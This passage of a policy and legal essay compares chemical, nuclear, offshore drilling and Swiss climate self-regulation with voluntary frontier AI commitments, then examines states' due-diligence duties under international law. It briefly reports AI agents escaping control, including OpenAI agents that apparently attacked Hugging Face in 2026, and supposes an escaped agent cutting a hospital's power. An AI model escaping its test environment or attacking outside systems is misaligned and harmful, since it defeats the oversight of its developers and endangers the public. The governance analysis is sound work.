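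Two studies found that third-party certification had no significant effect on accidents or emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 plants from 1996 to 2010 and compared the change in members' accidents after 2005 with the change in other companies' accidents. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, made the same comparison for emissions at 821 plants. An early draft of the 2019 paper suggested that certification reduced pollution, and people still cite that draft, but the published version does not support the claim.

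The record on accidents is a little better for the programme's first years. Li and colleagues cite research which found that members had fewer accidents than comparable companies between 1988 and 2001. In their own analysis of 1995 to 2010, they found no such advantage. They suggest that the benefit may have been limited to early members, or that the rest of the industry caught up. The United States also introduced a federal standard on preventing chemical accidents in 1992, and by 2002 the association recognised that regulation had caught up with its code.

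These findings cast doubt on the Accord's promise of outside audits. Responsible Care's certifiers checked management practices too, and they had no power to close a plant. Confirming that a company follows its own procedures may do little good if those procedures are lax.

Responsible Care may still have achieved its founders' main aim, which was to protect chemical companies from the harm caused by one another's accidents. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one firm harmed other chemical firms more after a major crisis in the industry, and less once the programme existed. But the programme does not seem to have measurably reduced the companies' pollution, so a government that treated the industry's improved reputation as evidence of safety would have been misled.

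### How nuclear utilities police one another

The American nuclear industry started from a similar position. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated wanted the federal regulator to set strict standards and the industry to also set and police its own standards. In December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit run by a board of senior industry executives.

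The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO in 2011 as a possible model for oil companies. At that time 26 utilities ran 104 reactors on 66 sites, and INPO inspected each site every two years:

1. The team spends two weeks studying data from the plant. It has about 20 members. A third of them are permanent INPO staff, a third are on loan from utilities for up to two years, and a third come from other utilities for that inspection only.
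2. The team spends two weeks on site watching operators work, including in a simulated control room, and then writes a private report.
3. The plant answers with a plan to fix what the team found. INPO passes useful lessons to other plants without naming the site.
4. INPO grades the site from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year its president reads out every grade at a closed meeting of the 26 chief executives. One whose plant has a 4 must explain why on the spot, and a 5 leads to a shutdown, though no site had received one since the late 1980s.

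The executives at that meeting have money at stake in one another's plants. The Congressional Research Service (2025) explains how the Price-Anderson Act, the federal law on nuclear liability, divides the bill for harm to the public. Each site carries $500 million of private insurance, and if an accident costs more, all the large reactors in the country share the excess equally, up to about $158 million each. Suppose there are 100 reactors and an accident does $5.5 billion of damage. The insurer pays the first $500 million, and the owner of every reactor, however safe, then owes $50 million. The whole pool is worth more than $16 billion, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. (The NRC is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator.)

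Devanney, a blogger who thinks INPO does far better than the NRC, argues that the utilities created INPO because the accident made them realise that this shared liability made them one another's insurers. That is part of the explanation, but the charge per reactor was much smaller in 1979 than it is now. The utilities had more to fear from the public and the government, which could close the industry down. Even without a second accident, Three Mile Island stopped the industry from expanding for three decades.

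Insurance also gives utilities a reason to take INPO's grades seriously. An industry-owned mutual company insures plants against on-site damage, reviews their INPO grades each year and charges badly rated plants higher premiums. No utility has tried to leave INPO. A utility that left would have to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and would probably lose its cover.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) backs up the industry's own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The NRC licenses every reactor, carries out its own inspections and can shut a plant. INPO keeps its grades confidential but meets the NRC four times a year and tells it about serious problems at particular plants. The best example of why this backing matters is the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported widespread safety problems there,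 including staff asleep at work. INPO sent more inspectors and sharper letters, but the owner, Philadelphia Electric, did not satisfy them. INPO knew that the plant was dangerous and badly managed, but the reactor kept running until the NRC ordered the plant to shut. When the company proposed a plan for reopening, an industry panel convened by INPO condemned the plan, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

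### How much credit INPO deserves

American reactors run much better than they did in the 1980s, when a typical reactor produced about 63 per cent of its maximum output and shut down automatically about seven times a year. When World Nuclear News published *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, the figures were about 91 per cent and zero. The article draws on James Ellis, then president of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), who had an interest in a favourable account. In a later presentation, Ellis attributed INPO's success partly to insurance rates, numerical grades and independence from its members.

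Every nuclear utility belongs to INPO, so no one can compare members with non-members, as King and Lenox did for Responsible Care. The NRC also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, so we cannot credit the improvement to INPO alone. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has accused INPO of inspecting some plants too gently and questioned whether an inspector paid by the industry can be impartial. Still, the oil spill commission judged that INPO had helped, and the Peach Bottom case supports that view.

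INPO also offers an answer to the argument that only companies have the expertise to judge their own technology. It has matched the industry's salaries and borrowed its staff, which a government agency can rarely do. The commission concluded that self-policing can narrow the gap in a regulator's knowledge but is "not a substitute for government".

In offshore drilling, the US government relied on safety standards written mostly by the American Petroleum Institute, which also lobbied for the industry. Company officials told the national commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill that the institute's standards had sunk to the "lowest common denominator" that almost every operator could meet, and the federal regulator adopted many of them as rules. The institute also resisted a requirement for companies to have a complete safety management system, which Britain had imposed almost two decades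 earlier. From 2004 to 2009, offshore workers in American waters died at more than four times the rate of those in European waters, though many of the same companies operated in both.

Two other industries that were left almost entirely to regulate themselves did badly. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator, let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. Its chairman ended the programme in 2008, calling it "fundamentally flawed". Electric utilities avoided regulation of coal ash with a voluntary plan, and in 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of the ash. These examples were chosen as warnings, so they do not show how often voluntary schemes fail.

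### Switzerland's deadline

Switzerland's CO₂ Act of 1999 gave businesses the first chance to cut emissions through voluntary measures, but required the government to introduce a levy if those measures looked likely to fall short. The Act aimed to reduce carbon dioxide from fuel use to 10 per cent below the 1990 level by 2010, with separate targets of 15 per cent for heating and industrial fuels and 8 per cent for motor fuels. Companies could avoid the levy by accepting a binding limit on their emissions, but a company that missed its limit would owe the levy it had avoided, with interest.

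By 2005 the Swiss government had concluded that voluntary measures would not be enough. In January 2008 it introduced the levy on heating and industrial fuels at 12 francs per tonne of carbon dioxide, and later raised it in steps to 120 francs. The levy did not cover motor fuels. Fuel importers had offered instead to add a small charge to petrol and diesel, known as the climate cent, and spend the money on cutting emissions at home and abroad.

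Swiss emissions from heating fell over the target period, while emissions from transport stayed above their 1990 level. This suggests that the levy made the difference but does not prove it, because insulating a building is easier than persuading people to drive less. The early voluntary phase was useful because companies learned to measure their emissions and draw up targets. Legislators had already decided what would follow if the promises failed, so the policy could move forward whether or not companies kept them. Even so, the European Court of Human Rights later found Swiss climate policy inadequate in *KlimaSeniorinnen*.

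### What the wider research adds

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, reviewed many voluntary environmental schemes in *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Policy* (2003). Most had met their targets, but it found only a few cases where the environment had improved clearly more than it would have anyway. An industry that sets its own targets can choose ones it expects to reach, so meeting them does not show that the promises made a difference.

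*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), by Jodi Short and Michael Toffel, examines when American industrial plants kept their commitments to find and correct their own breaches of environmental law. Plants were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were less likely to do so when they had made the commitment under an explicit threat of punishment, and plants with bad records were the least reliable. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can build on a company's willingness to comply but cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

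In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* (Tuck School of Business), Andrew King found that effective programmes use pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation to discipline members, and that they need clear and impartial checks, often by third parties. Officials in Japan and Europe have also used the threat of stricter rules to persuade companies to join voluntary programmes (Vidovic and Khanna, 2011).

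### Whether frontier AI has the same advantages

Self-regulation in frontier AI is more like the chemical industry's than the nuclear industry's, although the number of companies is closer to that of the nuclear industry.

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO in 2011 | Frontier AI under the Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Up to 160 | 26 | 6 |
| Who checks | The company | Inspectors from INPO and other utilities | Company staff and an auditor the company chooses |
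| Who sees the result | The trade association | Rival chief executives, the insurer and, for serious problems, the regulator | The company's own board |
| Worst consequence | Expulsion, never used | Loss of insurance, or closure by the regulator | None |

There are so few leading AI developers that each can watch the others and notice if one stops co-operating. But regulation limited competition between nuclear utilities, so a utility in Pennsylvania lost no customers by lending engineers to a plant in Illinois. An AI developer that sent engineers to inspect a rival would be helping a competitor, and the rival would worry about its trade secrets. The oil spill commission expected the same difficulty among drilling companies. Embedding evaluators from outside the industry would avoid some of it. Another difference is that all of INPO's members answered to a single regulator, whereas several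 AI developers are in China and Europe.

AI developers share a reputation only in part. Voters and legislators may react to one company's accident by regulating them all, and the incidents of 2026 have pushed Congress in that direction. But business customers can easily tell OpenAI from Anthropic, and a company that looks safer than its rivals may gain from their troubles. That encourages each company to be careful but gives it little reason to improve safety at the others. A developer would care more about its rivals' safety if it had to help pay for their accidents, which no law requires.

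Concern for a shared reputation tends to become a strong motive for companies only after a disaster. The chemical industry created Responsible Care after the Bhopal gas leak, and the US nuclear industry created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the Three Mile Island accident. If loss of control over AI could be irreversible, the AI industry cannot wait for a disaster before organising itself. The Hugging Face attack did relatively little damage, and it may serve as an early warning if companies and governments take it seriously.

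Measuring results is harder for AI than for any of the other industries. A chemical plant's emissions are measured in pounds, a reactor's automatic shutdowns are easy to count, and the Swiss could compare tonnes of carbon dioxide with a target. There is no agreed measure of how close a model is to escaping human control. Counting escapes would help, but a company may miss some, and a low count may only mean that it has not looked. King and Lenox could study Responsible Care only because a law made every plant report its emissions, and they thought such a study would be almost impossible in many other industries. The nearest equivalent for AI is the duty to report safety incidents under the state laws.

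The largest difference is the threat of government action. King and Lenox, borrowing a phrase from a study of INPO, call the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", and suggest that self-regulation needs penalties administered by "informed outsiders". No standing American body licenses frontier AI models or can routinely stop one. The bills in Congress would create such powers, and fear of them may already be making companies more careful. That fear will fade if the bills fail, whereas the Swiss levy was already law when businesses were making their promises.

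## When voluntary commitments count towards due diligence

American nuclear utilities police one another under a public regulator that can step in when they fail. Several writers on AI governance want a similar arrangement, in which developers write most of the technical rules and the state adds what companies cannot provide. On this view, a frontier safety framework counts towards a state's duty to prevent harm, but only if a public authority can check the developer's work and make the developer follow the framework.

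### What the state has to add

A developer can set a sensible threshold, run an honest test and hire a capable auditor. But it cannot bind itself for long, because it can rewrite its own policy. It rarely knows what its rivals' tests have found, and it has no authority to decide how much danger people in other countries should accept.

Kierans and colleagues argue that negligence law already gives voluntary standards some force, and they take flight software as one of their models. Its makers follow DO-178C, a standard written by RTCA, a private body with many industry members. The standard requires them to document their work so that an outsider can trace each requirement to the code and tests that meet it. The American and European aviation authorities audit compliance, and a company that fails faces legal consequences. A government could likewise start from the tests and safeguards in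 OpenAI's or Anthropic's framework and send inspectors to check whether the company uses them.

Co-regulation can fail when the state relies too heavily on the company's employees. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the certification work for the 737 MAX, and Boeing staff misled officials about its new flight-control software. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A regulator needs enough of its own experts to notice when a company's account is wrong.

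*From Compute to Coercion*, the conference abstract on companies that rent out computing power, proposes using those companies as regulatory intermediaries, private firms that help a government supervise others. The law might require them to identify customers, keep records, report certain high-risk activity and suspend access in defined cases, while the state would keep its international duty. The abstract concerns influence operations, cyberattacks and surveillance, not loss of control, but a cloud provider could also tell a government that a customer had begun an unusually large training run. This would work less well for Google, which trains models in its own data centres and would be reporting on itself.

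Supporters of co-regulation disagree about how much compulsion it needs. Kierans and colleagues suggest certification by a federal body. Because they expect political resistance to a compulsory scheme, they also consider offering developers a cap on liability in return for strict safety practices, as the Price-Anderson Act does for nuclear power. Companies would probably accept this. But a cap limits what victims can recover, and after an AI accident many of them might live abroad. A state that offered the cap would leave people it has a duty to protect uncompensated for some of their losses, unless it paid the difference itself.

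### The court's elements as a checklist

In paragraphs 280 to 300 of its climate opinion, the International Court of Justice set out the elements that determine what due diligence requires. These elements are a good test of co-regulation because companies can supply some of them, but only a public authority can supply the others.

Mayer (2026), in *The ICJ's application of customary international law to climate change mitigation*, thinks the opinion hints at something close to a checklist, though the court did not call it one: a set of signs by which judges could assess a state's effort as a whole. On his reading, if a state repeatedly failed to take the steps a careful state would take, a court could presume a breach and leave the state to prove otherwise. He sees a similar method in the Swiss climate case, where the European Court of Human Rights inferred a breach from critical gaps in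 Switzerland's conduct.

This approach suits AI because judges could use it without deciding how safe a model must be. Judge Nolte, in a declaration attached to the climate opinion, warned that deriving fixed emission targets from custom would draw courts into making climate policy. A court that had to choose an acceptable chance of an AI system escaping would have the same problem, but it could easily find out whether anyone inspects developers. Mayer also thinks a court could look for inconsistency in a state's conduct. For example, a government that tests models for hacking ability because it considers them dangerous would have to explain why it does not test whether they resist human control.

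Mayer writes about emissions, and he accepts that courts have not yet settled which signs matter and how much weight each deserves. The elements should not count equally. According to the court, states "must" have a system of regulation, while due diligence only "sometimes" implies a duty to notify other states.

The table treats each arrangement as though the host state had nothing else.

| Element | Company frameworks alone | The Accord in December 2026 | A statute requiring audits and incident reports, as in Illinois |
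|---|---|---|---|
| Rules that bind operators | No | No | Yes |
| Monitoring | No | Partly: an outside auditor who reports to the company's board | Partly: depends on who picks the auditor and who reads the audit |
| Enforcement | No | No | Partly: legal duties, but no routine power to stop a model |
| Information the state seeks for itself | No | No | Partly: mostly about past failures |
| Use of current standards | Partly: some good practice, unevenly spread | Partly: common standards still to come | Partly: depends on what the law requires |
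| Effort matching capability | No, for a rich state | No, for the United States | Partly: one state's effort, not the country's |
| Precaution | Partly: thresholds the company can change | Partly: covers training, but sets no threshold | Partly: audits come before harm, incident reports after it |
| Risk assessment | Partly: no public review | Partly: outside review, but not for the government | Partly: adequate if a public body can reject it |
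| Notice to other states | No | No | No |

### Where each arrangement falls short

A framework that no law requires fails the first three rows of the table, because a government that has set no rules has none to monitor or enforce. The Accord does slightly better on monitoring because it promises an external auditor, but a company that ignored the auditor's findings would not break any law.

A statute like the one in Illinois could use the same auditors and tests and still satisfy the first row, because the company would have to submit to them. How much monitoring it provides depends on the details. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Keith (2026) reported a discussion in which Doug Fiefia, sponsor of Utah's frontier bill, said Utah lawmakers were considering how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their own auditors. Matt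 Schruers, who leads a technology industry association, said lawmakers first had to define what an audit would measure, and suggested drawing on bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. A public office could address both problems by publishing the criteria and assigning auditors from an approved list. The company would pay, and the auditor would send the same report to the company and the office.

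Even a good audit law is incomplete if officials can penalise a company but cannot stop it. A penalty may make a developer more careful next time, but it does nothing about a model that is already escaping.

The court also requires states to actively seek the scientific information they need. A government that relies only on frameworks or the Accord sees only what companies choose to release. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the executive order of June 2026 also requires agencies to expand their oversight of advanced systems. But the government will learn little about loss of control from this order, because developers may refuse access and the tests concern hacking. A statute can require companies to report incidents whether or not they want to, though these reports mostly describe things that have already gone wrong.

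Company frameworks are most useful in the row on current standards. The International Law Commission (2001) said in its commentary to Article 3 that a host state must pass legislation incorporating accepted international standards, which are then a reference point for judging the state's measures. No accepted standard exists for loss of control, so the best guide is what careful developers already do. The best practices in the published frameworks are well ahead of what a typical company does, so a legislature could raise most developers' standards considerably without inventing new tests.

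Due diligence requires much more of the United States than of less capable countries, because it has classified tests, well-funded agencies and a Congress that can legislate. An arrangement that might be enough for a poorer country with one small developer is not enough for the United States.

All three arrangements include some precaution, but a company's promise may depend on what its competitors do, as Anthropic's promise to delay a model does. A national law can largely solve this problem by binding all of a country's developers at once, though not their foreign rivals.

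No company can notify and consult other states on its government's behalf. The Commission traces the duty of notice to *Corfu Channel*, where the court based Albania's duty to warn ships on "elementary considerations of humanity". A neighbouring state may learn a great deal from a developer's public report, but it cannot agree protective measures with the developer as it could with the host government. Illinois cannot notify and consult foreign governments either, because the federal government conducts foreign relations. This gap is the easiest to close, since a federal official could pass incident reports and audit findings to other governments.

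On Mayer's approach, a state that had only company frameworks or only the Accord would probably face a presumption of breach, because it would lack the binding rules and enforcement that the court treated as necessary. The United States could try to rebut the presumption by citing its state laws and the episode in which federal officials made Anthropic suspend access to a model. A national law that required audits and incident reports and let officials stop a dangerous model would probably satisfy the duty, even if companies wrote most of the thresholds, provided the government also notified other states. The European Union is closer to this, because the European Commission can demand documents, evaluate a general-purpose model itself and fine its provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

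### Who may carry out the risk assessment

Article 7 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles requires a state to assess the possible harm to other states before it authorises a hazardous activity. Operators may do the assessment under the state's guidelines, and a private body may evaluate it if the government accepts responsibility for the conclusions.

For a frontier model, the procedure might run as follows:

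1. A regulator lists the dangers that developers must test for, including loss of control, and the evidence it expects.
2. Before a large training run, and again before wider use of the model, the developer carries out the assessment and hands over its results.
3. A public institute, or a private evaluator that the government has appointed, examines the raw results, repeats some tests and may demand others.
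4. The government allows the work, sets conditions or refuses, and answers to other states for its decision.

Medicines regulators already work in much the same way. Drug companies pay for most trials of their own products, and the regulator reviews the data before deciding on a licence. Similarly, a developer's own test can be acceptable because the reviewer can catch a weak test or an optimistic conclusion. Without the reviewer, the company that profits from a release also decides whether the evidence is good enough.

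Since the evaluating authority may be private, the United States could designate the auditors that companies hire under the Accord. The government would have to receive their reports and accept responsibility for their conclusions, and the Accord provides for neither. It would also have to check the auditors' independence, because a developer can replace an auditor who rejects its tests.

The Commission left most of an assessment's contents to domestic law, but the assessment must cover possible harm to people, property and the environment in other states. A test of whether a model can copy itself meets only part of this requirement, because it does not estimate what would happen abroad if the model did. The commentary gives a fuller example by listing what a 1991 convention on cross-border environmental assessment requires, including the option of not going ahead, the assumptions behind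 the predictions, the gaps in knowledge and a summary for non-specialists. A company has little reason to write seriously about not building its own model, so a public reviewer would have to insist on it.

A major change to an existing activity needs a new authorisation. The commentary's examples include extra production capacity and the large-scale use of new technology. Comparable changes in AI might be a much larger training run or letting a model do research on its successors without human direction.

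Parts of this procedure would need adapting for AI. Under Article 8, the host state sends its assessment to the states likely to be affected and waits up to six months for their replies before deciding, although they have no veto. That is a long wait when developers release several models a year. An escaped AI system could also affect almost any country, so the host might have to consult nearly all of them. On a similar problem with emissions, the International Court of Justice said that states may reasonably assess risk through general procedures covering many activities, but should assess particularly significant projects individually (paragraph 298). A government could likewise consult other states once about its general rules for frontier models, and separately about the few training runs most likely to produce a new dangerous capability.

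### Whether a state can be in breach before any harm

Suppose the host state relies only on company frameworks, and no AI system has yet escaped and hurt anyone. If a neighbouring state complains, the host will reply that nothing has happened. Its best authority is Article 14(3) of the UN General Assembly's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), under which a state that must prevent a given event breaches its obligation when the event occurs.

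That rule does not help if the obligation is to supervise dangerous companies with due care, because the host is already failing to do that. In paragraph 444 of the climate opinion, the court gave failing to regulate emissions and failing to conduct impact assessments as examples of wrongful acts. According to paragraph 445, a state's obligations to stop its wrongful act and not repeat it apply "irrespective of the existence of harm".

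The breach would probably continue for as long as the state failed to act. Crawford, in *The International Law Commission's Articles on State Responsibility*, gives the example of a continuing breach in which a state keeps a law in force that violates its treaty obligations. Failing to pass a law that custom requires is slightly different, but the state could also end that breach at any time by legislating. It is harder to say when the breach began, and the climate court left questions of timing to be decided case by case.

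A neighbouring state might find it easier to complain about procedure. The court treats assessing risk and notifying other states as separate obligations, and a state may have to answer for each. In *Pulp Mills*, Uruguay lost on co-operation but not on pollution. A host state could likewise be in breach because it had never assessed the risk from its developers or consulted anyone about it.

A court would therefore probably accept that a state can break its duty before any accident happens. The neighbour would still have to show a risk of significant harm, because the duty to prevent does not arise without one.

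### What a claimant would have to prove

Causation matters only if the claimant wants reparation for damage. The court then requires a causal link between the breach and the injury and will not presume one, but other causes of the injury do not excuse the state.

If an escaped AI agent cut off a foreign hospital's electricity, the injured state would first have to show that the agent caused the power cut, and proving this would depend largely on the developer's logs. Causation may be easier to prove than in a climate case, because greenhouse gases from every country mix in the atmosphere, whereas investigators can sometimes trace an attack to a single company. OpenAI, for example, concluded that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face.

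The injured state then has to show that the host's failure to regulate led to the escape. The link is fairly direct if the law should have required a check of the test environment's internet connection, and that check would have revealed the opening the agent used. If the agent escaped by a method nobody had foreseen, an audit might have changed nothing. The same difficulty prevented an award of compensation in the Bosnian genocide case. A claimant would do better to identify one missing measure that would have stopped the accident than to argue that the host had no AI law.

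Claimants may get some help with proof. A June 2001 draft of the Commission's commentary placed a heavier burden of proof on the host state, but a draft carries little authority. The presumption Mayer describes is more useful, though it helps prove the breach but not the cause of the damage. In exceptional cases, a court may award a lump sum based on what is fair if the evidence leaves the extent of the damage uncertain.

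### Who could bring a claim, and where

An injured state can demand that the host stop its breach, promise not to repeat it and make reparation. Other states may also have a claim if the host owes the obligation to the international community as a whole (an obligation *erga omnes*). The court included the duty to prevent significant cross-border harm from greenhouse gases among these obligations because all states share an interest in the atmosphere and the high seas. A state that has suffered no damage can demand an end to the breach and reparation for the victims, but not compensation for itself.

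It is less clear that any state could bring such a claim over AI, since a data centre is not a shared resource like the atmosphere. The argument for allowing one would be stronger if the feared loss of control threatened every country and not only one neighbour's power grid.

The claimant also needs a court with jurisdiction, which depends on the host's consent. The United States, China and France do not accept the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. Britain and Canada accept it with reservations, so a state worried about Google DeepMind's work in London or Cohere's in Canada would have a better chance of a hearing. Some treaties give the court jurisdiction over disputes, but none deals specifically with frontier AI.

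The other routes are weaker. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles, a party to an unresolved dispute may insist on an impartial fact-finding commission. Such a commission would be well suited to finding out what went wrong in a developer's test, but the articles are not a treaty, so the host state could refuse. The United States has not joined the protocol that lets individuals complain to the Human Rights Committee, but it has accepted the committee's procedure for complaints between states. That procedure can lead to conciliation but not to a binding judgment.

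The General Assembly could request another advisory opinion without American consent. It asked for the climate opinion in March 2023 and received it in July 2025, so an opinion on AI might take more than two years after states agree on a question. The court would probably describe the law in general terms. In the climate case, it declined to decide whether any particular state was responsible.

Governments may therefore argue about this duty for years, mostly through diplomats, without a ruling. The checklist helps in these talks because a neighbour can ask the host what it has done about each element, and even a vague answer would be informative.

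### How long a voluntary phase can last

A government may say that it relies on companies' promises only while it drafts a law. International law leaves some room for this. The Commission's commentary to Article 6 accepts that it might be unreasonable to apply a new authorisation requirement to existing activities immediately, and that operators may need a suitable period to comply. The state decides whether those activities must stop in the meantime. But this grace period is for companies adjusting to rules the state has already adopted, so it supports only by analogy a voluntary phase before any rules exist. The climate opinion adds that limited means cannot justify "undue delay".

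A voluntary phase is easiest to defend if the government has set an end date, as Switzerland in effect did by legislating for its carbon levy in advance. In the meantime, the government also needs some power to obtain information and stop a dangerous project, and it should not weaken existing rules.

No court has said how long a state can rely on voluntary commitments and still meet its duty of due diligence. California's legislature passed SB 53 in September 2025, and the law applied from the following January. The European Union took over three years to adopt the AI Act, which covers far more. With existing laws to copy, a capable state should be able to bring a frontier AI law into force within one to two years, while a poorer state could reasonably take longer. Fiefia objected to a federal proposal that would block state rules for three years, telling the panel that "Three years is a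 lifetime in AI." The same objection applies to relying on voluntary commitments for three years.

The United States could argue that its two-year voluntary phase began with the Hugging Face attack in July 2026, when the danger became much harder to dispute, and so runs until mid-2028. January 2025 is a more convincing starting point, because the government then revoked existing reporting duties and chose to rely on companies' consent. From that date, the two years would end in January 2027. The bills before Congress might justify a short extension, but Fiefia was not confident of a comprehensive federal law within a year, and Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center did not expect one. The president could restore the 2023 reporting duties without Congress, because Biden introduced them by executive order.
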